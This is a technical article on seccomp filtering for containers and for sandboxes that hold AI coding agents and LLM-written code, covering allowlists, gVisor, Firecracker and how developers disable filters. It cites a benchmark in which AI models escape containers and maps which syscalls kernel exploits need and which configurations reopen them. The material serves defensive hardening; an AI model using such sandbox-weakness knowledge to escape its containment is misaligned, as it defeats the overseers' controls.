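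*Confine* applies static analysis to a whole container, including the main program and its dependencies, and can restrict system calls and their arguments. Its developers tested this version on 27 Docker images. An earlier version from 2020 blocked at least 145 of 326 system calls for more than half of 150 images.

Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, try to make up for the excess calls on a static allowlist by checking suspicious ones while the program runs. When the program makes such a call, such as one the analysis found only through a function pointer, a kernel module reads the program's stack to see which functions led to it. If the path doesn't match one from the analysis, the module refuses the call. The check slowed programs by about 1%. An attacker who forged the whole stack could fool it, though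 the researchers consider that difficult. The larger obstacle for most operators is the need for a custom kernel module and specially compiled libraries. Seccomp can enforce only the static list.

### Separating start-up from steady running

Many programs need a large share of their system calls only during startup. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) cites an experiment in which a MySQL container used 116 calls while starting and 58 afterward. A filter applied once the database is ready could therefore allow about half as many calls.

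A process can add seccomp filters but never remove one, so it can only tighten its restrictions as it runs. The program therefore starts under a filter that covers both start-up and the later phase, then adds a stricter one. As Jia and colleagues point out, any call the program needs later must already be allowed during start-up. Their modified version of seccomp, which can track the program's phase, cut the calls available during start-up by up to 55.4% compared with ordinary filters, but it requires a modified kernel.

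The usual mistake is to drop a call too early. A server may reload its settings or start a new worker process hours after it began, and these tasks often need the same calls as start-up. The method suits servers because they begin taking requests at a recognizable point. Canella and colleagues note that browsers, office programs and PDF readers have a less clear division between start-up and later work.

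### A sandbox for short Python programs

Wan and colleagues considered it useless to record the system calls of a bare Python image, because Python code can potentially make any call. They instead installed the web framework Django on the image and recorded 74 calls. The operator of a Python sandbox can still write a useful allowlist by deciding what the programs may do. For example, a service might run short programs written by a language model, each of which reads an input file, calculates something and prints the result.

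On a 64-bit PC with the standard C library, the list might look like this. The exact names vary with the versions of Python and the library.

| Purpose | Typical calls | Allow for untrusted code? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage memory | brk, mmap, munmap, mprotect | Yes |
| Read files and load modules | openat, read, pread64, fstat, newfstatat, lseek, getdents64, close | Yes |
| Print results and exit | write, exit_group | Yes |
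| Use locks, signals and random numbers | futex, rt_sigaction, rt_sigreturn, getrandom | Yes |
| Create threads | clone, clone3 | Only if a package needs them |
| Start other programs | fork, vfork, execve, pipe2, wait4 | No |
| Use the network | socket, connect, sendto, recvfrom | No |

The operator can't put this list in the container's profile, because runc needs execve to start Python. Instead, the container can start under Docker's default profile and load the interpreter and any approved packages. Just before the untrusted code runs, the Python process sets the no_new_privs flag and adds the stricter filter to itself. If a package has already started threads, the process must apply the filter to them too, which a seccomp flag allows.

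This list should stop several bugs that the default profile did not. Copy Fail, SCTPhantom and DepthFirst's bug all need a socket, and Dirty Pipe needs splice, which isn't on the list. GhostLock needs one thread to move another, so a single-threaded process that can't create more threads should be unable to trigger it.

Importing a package written purely in Python works because it uses the same file calls as loading the interpreter. Importing NumPy, the standard package for numerical work, can fail if the filter blocks new threads, because NumPy's mathematics library normally starts several as it loads. The operator can import NumPy before adding the filter, limit it to one thread, or allow threads.

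An argument filter can allow new threads and still refuse new processes, because clone's flags arrive in a register:

| Request | Flags | Result of masking with 0x10000 | Filter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New thread | 0x3D0F00 | 0x10000 | Allow |
| New process | 0x1200011 | 0 | Refuse |

The filter also has to block fork and vfork, which are separate system calls, and return error 38 (ENOSYS) for clone3, as Docker's profile does. Allowing threads makes GhostLock possible again unless the filter also blocks the two futex operations that GhostLock needs.

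Some failures are harder to predict. Python's asyncio library, which lets a program run several tasks concurrently, internally creates a pair of connected Unix sockets even if the program never uses the network. A filter that refuses every kind of socket therefore breaks asyncio. The operator can allow socketpair, which creates the pair, while still refusing socket, but untrusted code can then create Unix socket pairs too.

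If the code tries to start a subprocess, even ls, Python raises a PermissionError. The operator could allow new processes and execve, but the allowlist would then have to include the system calls those processes make. Chestnut's compiler version found 24 calls for a small version of ls and 82 for git. Installing a package with pip, Python's package installer, also requires network access, and a compiler if the package isn't prebuilt.

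### Why coding agents don't fit a short list

A coding agent chooses its tools as it works, so the operator can't record or statically analyze them beforehand. Its start-up phase also never ends, because the agent may install and start new programs at any time. An allowlist that covered shells, compilers, package managers, test runners and debuggers would probably be close to Docker's default profile.

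*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that much open-source agent software and local developer tooling relies on standard Docker isolation. In its benchmark, leading AI models could escape from containers with known weaknesses. One newer model has effectively solved the benchmark.

In late 2025, the Linux sandboxes of two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used denylists, which allow every system call except a few, rather than allowlists. When a command had no permission to use the network, Codex's filter blocked connect, bind, listen and similar calls, along with ptrace, and allowed new sockets only if they were Unix sockets. Codex controlled file access with Landlock, a Linux Security Module (LSM) that lets a program restrict which paths it can use.

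Claude Code's filter stopped commands from opening Unix sockets, which they might have used to reach local services such as the one that controls Docker. A separate network namespace, with a proxy as the only way out, controlled internet access. This setup requires creating namespaces, which can fail inside a default Docker container.

These filters restrict what an agent may connect to but do little to keep an exploit away from the kernel. Codex's socket rule would have stopped Copy Fail, but only because AF_ALG is not a Unix socket. Claude Code's rule would have allowed the same socket, and neither filter would have stopped GhostLock's futex calls. That priority makes sense for an agent working on its owner's laptop, where the most likely harm is a deleted file or a leaked password. A service that runs strangers' agents side by side needs more protection for the kernel. Both companies revise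 their products often, so users should check the rules in the version they have.

### Exploits run against default containers

Few researchers have run large numbers of exploits against containers, and the main study, *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* by Lin, Lei and colleagues, dates from 2018. They gathered 223 exploits published in 2016 and 2017. After discarding many near-duplicates and the exploits that failed on ordinary Linux, they tested the remaining 88 with Docker 17.09 in its default configuration, and 50 worked.

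That figure overstates Docker's failures, because most of the 50 were attacks on a web application or server inside the container, which Docker does not try to prevent. Of the 37 exploits meant to gain root privileges, only 4 worked.

Lin and colleagues counted an exploit as blocked if it worked on ordinary Linux but failed in the container. A root exploit had to gain all 38 capabilities that Linux then had, so one that became root with only the 14 that Docker grants counted as a failure. This is a reasonable way to measure danger to the host, but it tests exploits as published, and attackers can rewrite them. For example, all the Dirty COW exploits in the sample count as blocked, although Docker says its defaults did not fully stop the bug. Rewriting an exploit is also much easier now than in 2018, as McCune's CIFSwitch experiment showed. The defaults blocked 33 of 37 exploits, but that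 result probably overstates how well they would do now.

The study also doesn't measure seccomp alone. Lin and colleagues say the root exploits failed mainly because Docker limits capabilities. They credit seccomp with blocking some of the exploits from calling keyctl, mount and ptrace, but AppArmor also blocked the mounts. When they considered a container with CAP_NET_ADMIN, the number of working root exploits rose from 4 to 11.

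The four exploits that worked by default should have failed under a custom allowlist for the Python sandbox described above. Two used a bug in waitid, which waits for a child process to finish, and the other two used bugs in network sockets. The sandbox refuses sockets, and it can also refuse waitid because its programs have no child processes.

An allowlist for the container's program would have done little against flaws in the runtime. *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* (2021) examined 59 vulnerabilities in 11 runtimes and found nine public escape exploits. All nine relied on something that had leaked from the host into the container, as CVE-2024-21626 did later.

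### Vulnerabilities counted without running exploits

Studies of custom allowlists generally compare lists instead of running attacks, and they use different definitions of success.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | What "blocked" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2017 | Calls that eight images used in tests, and Docker's default profile | 66 to 105 calls allowed, instead of more than 300 | The tests never made the call; the study counts no vulnerabilities |
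| Canella and colleagues, 2020 | Lists for 18 programs, and the calls needed to exploit 175 kernel vulnerabilities | 62% to 64% of the vulnerabilities blocked on average | Every known way to exploit the vulnerability needs a call that isn't on the list |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Lists for 100 programs, and the calls that lead to vulnerable kernel functions | About 71 vulnerabilities blocked per program | The program can't freely use a call that leads to the vulnerable function |

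Canella and colleagues' average combines very different results for small and large programs. Ten of the 18 programs were tiny utilities such as pwd, which prints the current directory, and their allowlists blocked more than 80% of the vulnerabilities. For the eight larger programs, the figure was 36% to 38%, and for Nginx it was just under a third. Someone who runs a web server should expect a result similar to Nginx's. The researchers accounted for attackers who switch to an equivalent call, such as openat in place of open.

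Zhan and colleagues also tested mostly small programs, since 80 of the 100 were common Linux utilities. On average, the static lists allowed about 87 of 335 calls, though the programs used only about 14 in the researchers' runs. By the researchers' count, the extra check of the program's stack blocked up to 81% more vulnerabilities than *Confine*.

However, Docker's default profile already blocks some of the 71 vulnerabilities, so a custom allowlist adds less protection over the default than that total. The calls that Zhan and colleagues credit with the most blocked vulnerabilities include keyctl, add_key, mount and unshare, which the default profile already refuses. Many of the vulnerabilities also date from before 2018, and up-to-date kernels no longer have them. A comparison with the default profile, using only recent bugs, would be more useful to operators.

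All these lists check each call separately. *SFIP* (2022) describes seccomp as checking sequences of length one. A filter that checked longer sequences could block an order of calls that a program never uses, even if the program needs each of those calls. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a survey of cloud security, covers a study of the call sequences in 106 exploit programs. Operators can't apply such findings with ordinary seccomp, because its filters keep no record of earlier calls. Jia and colleagues' modified version can keep one, and they used it to implement *SFIP*'s checks.

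### Filtering gVisor instead of the tools

Allowlists work best for a program that doesn't change. Google's gVisor, which a cloud provider can use to run untrusted code, puts such a program, called the Sentry, between that code and the host. The Sentry behaves like a Linux kernel, intercepting the code's system calls and handling most of them itself. It runs under its own seccomp filter, so an attacker who takes it over controls a process with a short list of permitted calls.

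In 2019 the Sentry supported 211 system calls for the programs inside it but needed only 55 from the host. Its filter stays the same whatever an agent installs. But a tool may fail if it needs a call the Sentry doesn't support.

In *SecQuant*, Jang, Song and colleagues (2022) measured how many system calls get past different runtimes by running a test program that made nearly 200 different calls and recording which ones, or close equivalents, reached the host's kernel. Their results table includes Kata Containers, which uses microVMs.

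| Runtime | Calls tested | Calls that reached the host |
|---|---|---|
| runc | 188 | 176 |
| gVisor | 188 to 190, depending on the version | 35 to 37 |
| Kata Containers | 191 to 198, depending on the version | 43 to 44 |

The researchers then weighted each call by its importance in 298 exploit programs. By this measure, gVisor and Kata exposed the host 4.2 to 7.5 times less than ordinary runtimes. Jang and colleagues ran no exploits in the containers, so the result is a risk score, not a share of attacks stopped. Some weights are odd. Capset, which changes a process's capabilities, ranks as the riskiest call because of a single vulnerability from 2000 with the maximum severity score.

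The score also depends on how much weight is given to the calls that a runtime makes for its own purposes. When a program in one version of gVisor opened a file, gVisor made 20 futex calls on the host in addition to the calls that opened it. Jang and colleagues weighted such calls at a tenth of the normal value because an attacker has less control over them. That seems fair, but gVisor's advantage would shrink considerably if these calls were given full weight.

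An earlier measurement, which James Bottomley of IBM presented at a Linux conference in 2018, was less favorable to gVisor (Edge, 2018, *Measuring container security*). Bottomley measured how much of the host's kernel ordinary workloads used, and found gVisor about level with Docker, or worse in a test with a Python web server. Jang and colleagues tried many calls whether or not a normal program would make them, which is closer to what matters for untrusted code because an attacker doesn't behave like an ordinary workload.

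### Firecracker's filter and PwnEscape

In a Firecracker microVM, an agent's tools make system calls to the guest's own kernel, so a filter on the host doesn't check them. The filter applies to Firecracker itself, the host process that provides the virtual machine's disk and network devices. The jailer imposes this filter along with other restrictions.

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is a flaw in which the host kernel could mistake the length of a packet's header and send out 32 bytes of the host's memory with the packet, according to iTnews. When the guest sends a network packet, Firecracker passes it to the host with an ordinary write. The seccomp filter can't read the packet, so no rule could have separated a malicious packet from a normal one, and refusing the write would have cut off the guest's network.

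The follow-up exploit made the Firecracker process run a function of the attacker's choice. Without a filter, an attacker in control of a root process could then start a shell or mount a disk. A strict filter would block the system calls needed for either. Yibelo's demonstration doesn't show how much an attacker could still do, because it ran without the jailer and stopped after printing a message as proof.

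Even a strict filter might not have contained this attacker for long. Seccomp controls only the system calls a process makes, and the exploit could read and write the host's memory, including kernel data. With that access, the attacker might have attacked another process, or the kernel directly, instead of Firecracker.

The only complete remedy was to patch the host's kernel and reboot. Amazon listed kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed packages by the end of October, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs. Yibelo's team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning behind the research, at a cost of less than $700.

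## Coding agents whose tools fail under the filter

A coding agent runs whatever programs its task requires, and Docker's default seccomp profile blocks system calls that some of them need. The agent's own sandbox is often the first to fail. Codex, Claude Code and the Chromium browser create user namespaces to isolate the code they run, but Docker blocks user namespaces because they expose so much kernel code to attack. A common fix is to start the container with seccomp=unconfined, which removes the whole filter, including the rules unrelated to the failure.

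### What fails, and with what message

Codex and Claude Code build their Linux sandboxes with bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a tool that starts a program in new namespaces where it can access only chosen files. The table shows how running bubblewrap and other common tasks fail in a Docker container.

| Task | Refused call | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Running a command in Codex's sandbox | clone or unshare, asking for a user namespace | "bwrap: No permissions to create a new namespace" |
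| Starting Chromium with its sandbox on | The same | "Failed to move to new namespace", ending in "Operation not permitted" |
| Building a container image inside a container | unshare, mount | Varies by tool, usually with "Operation not permitted" |
| Unpacking an archive in a new image on an old host | fchmodat2 | "Cannot change mode to rwxrwxr-x: Operation not permitted" |
| Debugging with GDB | personality, with an unlisted value | A warning that GDB could not disable address space randomization |
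| Profiling with perf | perf_event_open | Advice to change a host setting, perf_event_paranoid |
| Running SteamCMD, a 32-bit program, on Docker 29.4.2 | socketcall | "failed to create socket, error [no name available] (38)" |
| Running Wine on Docker 29.4.2 | socketcall | "socket : Function not implemented" |

Some of these failures are only a nuisance. GDB prints a warning but carries on, because Docker allows `ptrace` on current kernels. Perf, however, can't count hardware events without `perf_event_open`, and changing the host's `perf_event_paranoid` setting doesn't help while the filter blocks that call.

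Docker's own developers ran into the archive error. Fchmodat2 is a recent call for changing a file's permissions, and the older host's filter didn't include it, so the filter returned EPERM. As with clone3, the error should have been ENOSYS. Docker had already disabled seccomp for its Debian package builds because of this error before a build for Fedora 40 hit it too. According to the commit message, the real solution is to change the error number in the profile.

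### Why people turn off the whole filter

The error "Operation not permitted" doesn't identify what refused the operation, which could be the seccomp filter, a missing capability, AppArmor, SELinux or a setting on the host. Sometimes the rest of the message is misleading. Alazhari's *Fix bwrap Error on Ubuntu 24.04 in Docker for Codex CLI* quotes bubblewrap's full message, which suggests turning on a kernel setting for user namespaces. Debian's notes indicate that modern Debian and Ubuntu systems already allow user namespaces by default, so in a Docker container the suggested change often does nothing.

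An agent's own filter can return the same error. Apache Magpie's troubleshooting guide for agent sandboxes describes signed git commits that fail with "No agent running". Claude Code's seccomp filter blocks git from opening a Unix socket, so git can't reach the program that holds the signing key. Running the container unconfined would not help, because Claude Code adds that filter itself.

Running the container without Docker's filter is the quickest way to find out whether the filter caused a failure. If the program then works, the developer knows the cause and already has a working command, so there is little reason to investigate further. But the test doesn't show which call the filter refused. To identify that call and allow it, the developer has to trace the program with a tool such as strace, compare the failed calls with the profile, and maintain a JSON file hundreds of lines long.

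In the Docker forum thread *Dockerizing Chrome Security Questions*, a user rejected privileged mode and CAP_SYS_ADMIN as too permissive for running Chrome. Disabling seccomp with the unconfined setting worked but was "maybe too loose", and the remaining option was a profile that someone else had written for Chrome. Docker doesn't make it easy to choose the narrower profile. On its seccomp page, Docker recommends against changing the default profile, then ends with a command that runs unshare in an unconfined container.

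The same thing happened after Docker blocked AF_VSOCK sockets. In a 2023 GitHub thread, a user reported running a build unconfined because it tested software that needs these sockets, but wanted "a proper solution". Neergaard suggested "entitlements", named permissions that an operator could add to a container one at a time, but closed the thread in April 2024 in favor of another issue. Another participant had tried running unconfined to fix a failed connection in Docker Desktop, but it made no difference. A maintainer replied that the problem must have a different cause.

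### Codex and the move to bubblewrap

Codex's sandbox used to run more easily inside a Docker container. In August 2025 it relied on Landlock and seccomp, according to OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (2025). Neither needs a new namespace, and Docker's profile allows both. A later version also tried to create a user namespace to make some folders read-only. OpenAI's *fix* let it continue with Landlock alone when a container refused the namespace. Version 0.115 then switched to bubblewrap, which can't build its sandbox without namespaces.

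Containers that run as root had an additional problem because Bubblewrap skipped the user namespace for root and requested the others directly, which requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns* makes Codex request a user namespace first. That should help in a container without a filter, but Docker's default profile blocks this request too.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two ways to run Codex inside a container. Users can keep Codex's sandbox if the container allows what bubblewrap needs, or treat the container as the boundary and turn off the inner sandbox with "danger-full-access". A related flag, --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox, also turns off approval prompts. OpenAI has recommended the second option in similar words since August 2025.

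Despite their names, neither option changes Docker's filter, so commands still can't create user namespaces or use the keyring. They can, however, read anything the agent can. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex credentials, and advises using this arrangement only with trusted repositories.

For the first choice, OpenAI added a "secure" development container in April 2026. OpenAI's *Containerized Development* (2026) describes a firewall that allows only listed destinations, and mentions two added capabilities, CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_NET_RAW. Vaughan's *Codex CLI in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) presents a configuration for this container that goes much further, adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN and running the container with both seccomp and AppArmor unconfined.

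If Vaughan's version matches OpenAI's file, the container's security comes mainly from controlling network traffic. The settings relax Docker's protection more than bubblewrap requires, although Vaughan writes that they relax it "just enough". Bubblewrap doesn't need the keyring calls or io_uring, and an unconfined container can use both. CAP_SYS_ADMIN also gives every root process in the container a privilege that many kernel exploits otherwise have to obtain through a user namespace.

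Other tools have adopted part of the same recipe. aibox, which generates development containers, adds seccomp=unconfined to the configuration whenever the user selects Codex. Its developers call this a "narrow" fallback, and it is narrower than privileged mode or CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which they advise against. They would prefer that users enable user namespaces on the host or in the container runtime. But every new project with Codex selected starts without Docker's filter, even if its owner has never seen an error.

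Accounts differ on what Codex does when bubblewrap fails. *Running Codex CLI in Devcontainers and Docker Sandboxes* (Vaughan, 2026) says that it falls back to full access. The aibox developers write that commands fail before they start, which fits the error Alazhari reported. A fallback would be more convenient but more dangerous, because the user might believe the sandbox was still on. OpenAI has added a startup check that tries to create a namespace and warns the user if it can't.

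### Claude Code's weaker nested mode

Claude Code's command sandbox is off unless the user enables it. Anthropic documents a different container error for it, "Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc: Operation not permitted", which means bubblewrap has created its namespaces but can't mount a fresh /proc. Removing the seccomp filter doesn't fix this error, because Docker hides sensitive parts of a container's /proc and the kernel then prevents a process in a user namespace from mounting a complete new copy.

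Anthropic's solution is a setting called enableWeakerNestedSandbox, which makes bubblewrap reuse the container's existing /proc. Sandboxed commands can then see information about other processes in the container. Anthropic has offered the setting since at least October 2025. The current documentation, for version 2.1.285, still warns that the setting "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only where something else provides the isolation.

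The weaker mode probably doesn't work under Docker's default seccomp profile, which blocks the namespaces before bubblewrap reaches /proc. A developer who fixes one error at a time could therefore end up with very little protection. Removing seccomp lets bubblewrap create a user namespace, but Docker's AppArmor profile then blocks its mounts. Removing AppArmor leads to the /proc error, and privileged mode may then look like the simplest fix.

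Claude Code can also respond to a failure by requesting to rerun the command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, but in the mode that bypasses permissions the command runs immediately. A rule that already allows a command, such as one covering everything that starts with curl, also approves the retry. An administrator can forbid these retries. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, but an administrator can make it refuse to start instead.

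Like Codex's bypass flag, a retry outside the agent's own sandbox leaves Docker's filter in place. Losing the sandbox is less harmful than losing the filter if the danger is a kernel exploit, but more harmful if the container holds passwords or access tokens.

### Browsers that visit strangers' websites

Playwright, a Microsoft tool for controlling browsers from code, once shipped a special seccomp profile for Chromium. Its developers then removed the profile and turned Chromium's sandbox off by default. They explained that most users found the profile too much trouble and ran without the sandbox anyway.

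Playwright's current advice depends on whether the website is trusted. Its *Docker* page explains that the Playwright image runs as root by default, which disables Chromium's sandbox, and says this is acceptable for testing a trusted site. For crawling other sites, it recommends an ordinary user and a copy of Docker's default seccomp profile that also allows clone, setns and unshare. The documentation for version 1.57 still gave this advice. Docker's filter stays on in both cases, so Playwright is a better example to follow than the Codex templates that remove it.

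An agent that searches the web for documentation visits untrusted sites, so it needs the second setup even if its owner thinks of the job as testing. A developer who copies the first command from the page gets a browser with no sandbox of its own, running in the same container as the agent's files and credentials.

Some systems run with neither the container's seccomp filter nor the application's own. In *Remove --disable-seccomp-filter-sandbox when starting chromium*, a thread on the forum of the hardware maker Toradex, a participant explains that a Chromium container ran this way because a newer image might crash on an older version of Docker that didn't recognize its system calls. Turning off both filters preserves compatibility, but it lets a compromised web page make any system call. A profile that returned ENOSYS for unknown calls would probably have avoided many of the crashes.

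### What game-server users did after Docker 29.4.2

A custom profile written to avoid running a container unconfined can still allow too much. Docker 29.4.2 blocked socketcall because of Copy Fail and cut off many 32-bit programs from the network. The workaround Docker describes is a custom profile that allows socketcall again but still refuses direct AF_ALG calls. One user who ran game servers published a profile that allowed both socketcall and direct AF_ALG calls.

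The user's post, *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, concerns AMP, a control panel for game servers. The user downloaded Docker's latest default profile and added a rule to allow AF_ALG. A test inside the container confirmed that AF_ALG sockets worked, but SteamCMD still failed. The user then kept that rule and also allowed socketcall, which solved the problem.

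The error number could have ruled out AF_ALG from the start. SteamCMD's message showed error 38, which Docker returned for socketcall but not for AF_ALG. But few people who run game servers would know this, and the news about Docker's update was mostly about AF_ALG. Another user, in *Windrose Docker instance fails with wine*, also asked whether AF_ALG was to blame. AMP had been updated at about the same time as Docker, which made the cause harder to find.

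The unnecessary rule was the more dangerous of the two, because it let the public Copy Fail script run as published on a vulnerable kernel.

The user also set the new profile for the whole Docker service instead of one container, so every container created afterward would use it by default. A web server or an agent's workspace on the same host would have lost its protection because SteamCMD needed a network connection. Passing the profile only to the game server's container would have avoided this, though AMP creates its own containers and may not make that easy.

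The post was otherwise careful. It kept seccomp on, told readers to install a patched kernel and reboot, and described the profile as temporary. It also corrected the idea that the change had "no security issues". But the profile stays in effect until someone removes it from Docker's settings. Docker replaced the ban on socketcall within days, in a release for which Moby's notes call the 29.4.2 problem a regression. Anyone who upgraded without removing the profile got the new AppArmor rule, if the host used AppArmor, but not the default seccomp rule or the rules against obsolete socket families that Docker added to the default profile in November.

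### What each fix reopens

A custom profile can be nearly as strict as Docker's or not much better than having no profile. The table compares the main choices for a container that otherwise uses Docker's defaults.

| Fix | What code in the container can newly reach | What seccomp still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow perf_event_open or one more value of personality | The code behind that call or value | Everything else on Docker's list |
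| Allow socketcall, on a version that blocks it | Every socket family through 32-bit calls, unless AppArmor or SELinux refuses it | Direct calls for refused families |
| Allow clone, setns and unshare | User namespaces and the kernel code they open, including nf_tables and ESP | Keyring calls, io_uring, mount |
| Also allow mount, umount and pivot_root | More filesystem code | Keyring calls, io_uring |
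| Run the failing tool in a second container | Whatever the second container's profile allows, but only from there | The full default list in the agent's container |
| Run the agent in a virtual machine | The guest's kernel | Depends on the filters inside the guest |
| Run unconfined | Every system call, subject to the other layers | Nothing |

When a debugger or profiler fails under the filter, the best fix is usually to allow the one system call it needs. perf_event_open can reveal a lot about the host, so the operator should allow it only for a single profiling session and then return to the default profile.

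The user-namespace exception lets an attacker reach CVE-2026-23111 and Fragnesia on an unpatched kernel. The adjusted profile still blocks CIFSwitch, which needs request_key, and CVE-2022-0185, which needs fsconfig. Running unconfined would allow both calls.

Playwright's three calls are enough for Chromium but not for bubblewrap, which also has to mount files and switch to a new root directory. A profile published by the GitHub user F30 for building images inside containers comes closer to what bubblewrap needs. It allows mount, the unmount calls, unshare and pivot_root, and still blocks the keyring and io_uring calls. The version from February 2026 predates Docker's AF_ALG rule and blocks only AF_VSOCK sockets, so it is better to apply the same additions to a current default profile.

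A seccomp exception applies to every program in the container. The filter can't read a program's name, so it can't allow unshare for bubblewrap and refuse it for an exploit. AppArmor can apply different rules to different programs. Ubuntu 24.04 and later use it to restrict user namespaces, even outside containers. Anthropic's instructions add an AppArmor profile that lifts this restriction only for bubblewrap, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* page gives a command that turns it off for the whole host. Anthropic's method is safer, especially on a machine that also runs unconfined containers.

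A second container works well for a browser, because the agent can control the browser over the network without sharing its own files. But that container still uses the host's kernel, so a page that breaks out of Chromium could go on to attack the host if the container's filter is loose. The agent also shouldn't start the container through the host's Docker socket, because, as Anthropic warns, access to this socket is effectively access to the host.

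A virtual machine avoids much of this. Docker offers one approach in Docker Sandboxes, where each agent can install packages and run containers without touching the host. According to Arrange Act Assert, a software development blog, each sandbox has its own Docker engine inside a microVM, so an agent's docker build command never reaches the host's engine. Vaughan notes in *Docker Sandboxes for Codex CLI* (2026) that Codex runs there without approval prompts by default because the microVM is the security boundary.

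Docker's promise that agents "can't harm your computer" is slightly overstated. An agent can still damage a project folder that the user shares with the microVM, or send the folder's contents to any destination the network rules allow. The microVM's separate kernel addresses the same danger that seccomp addresses in a container, but users still need to limit the agent's access to files and credentials.

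The same template can also carry different risks depending on where it runs. Vaughan describes each GitHub Codespace as a full virtual machine with its own Docker host. An exploit in an unconfined container there gives an attacker control of one developer's disposable machine. On a Linux laptop, the same settings expose the laptop's kernel, and on a shared build server they expose everyone's jobs.

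### Whether the inner sandbox is worth more

Loosening Docker's filter so that the sandbox can run inside the container is arguably reasonable. The filter doesn't prevent deleted files or leaked tokens, the most likely harms on a developer's own machine. Bubblewrap can hide files that a command doesn't need, and a proxy can restrict where the command connects.

Chromium has a stronger case for allowing user namespaces, because its own strict filter also keeps web page code away from most of the kernel. A hostile page could probably attack the kernel more easily from an unsandboxed browser under Docker's default profile than from a sandboxed browser in a container that allows user namespaces.

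Coding agents' sandboxes don't replace Docker's filter, because they leave most system calls open. If the operator removes the filter to make bubblewrap work, a hostile command inside bubblewrap may be able to attack the kernel through calls that Docker would have blocked. A successful kernel exploit would also defeat bubblewrap, which relies on the same kernel to enforce its restrictions.

The inner sandbox also covers only Claude Code's shell commands, while Docker's filter covers those plus its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. So in an unconfined container, neither layer would restrict a malicious package in an MCP server, even with Claude Code's sandbox switched on.

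Docker's filter and the inner sandbox can be used together. The sandbox needs a few namespace and mount calls, which justifies allowing those calls but not running the container unconfined. Once bubblewrap has set up the sandbox, the agent could add its own filter that blocks further namespaces. That would protect the kernel from sandboxed commands, though not from programs that the agent runs outside the sandbox. Landlock needs no exception in Docker's profile, but it can't give a command its own process list or network, as bubblewrap can.

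A profile with the namespace exception is a fair compromise for a trusted project on a patched personal machine. A service that runs strangers' agents on one kernel has much more to lose from the next nf_tables bug, so it would do better to give each customer a virtual machine and allow namespaces inside it.
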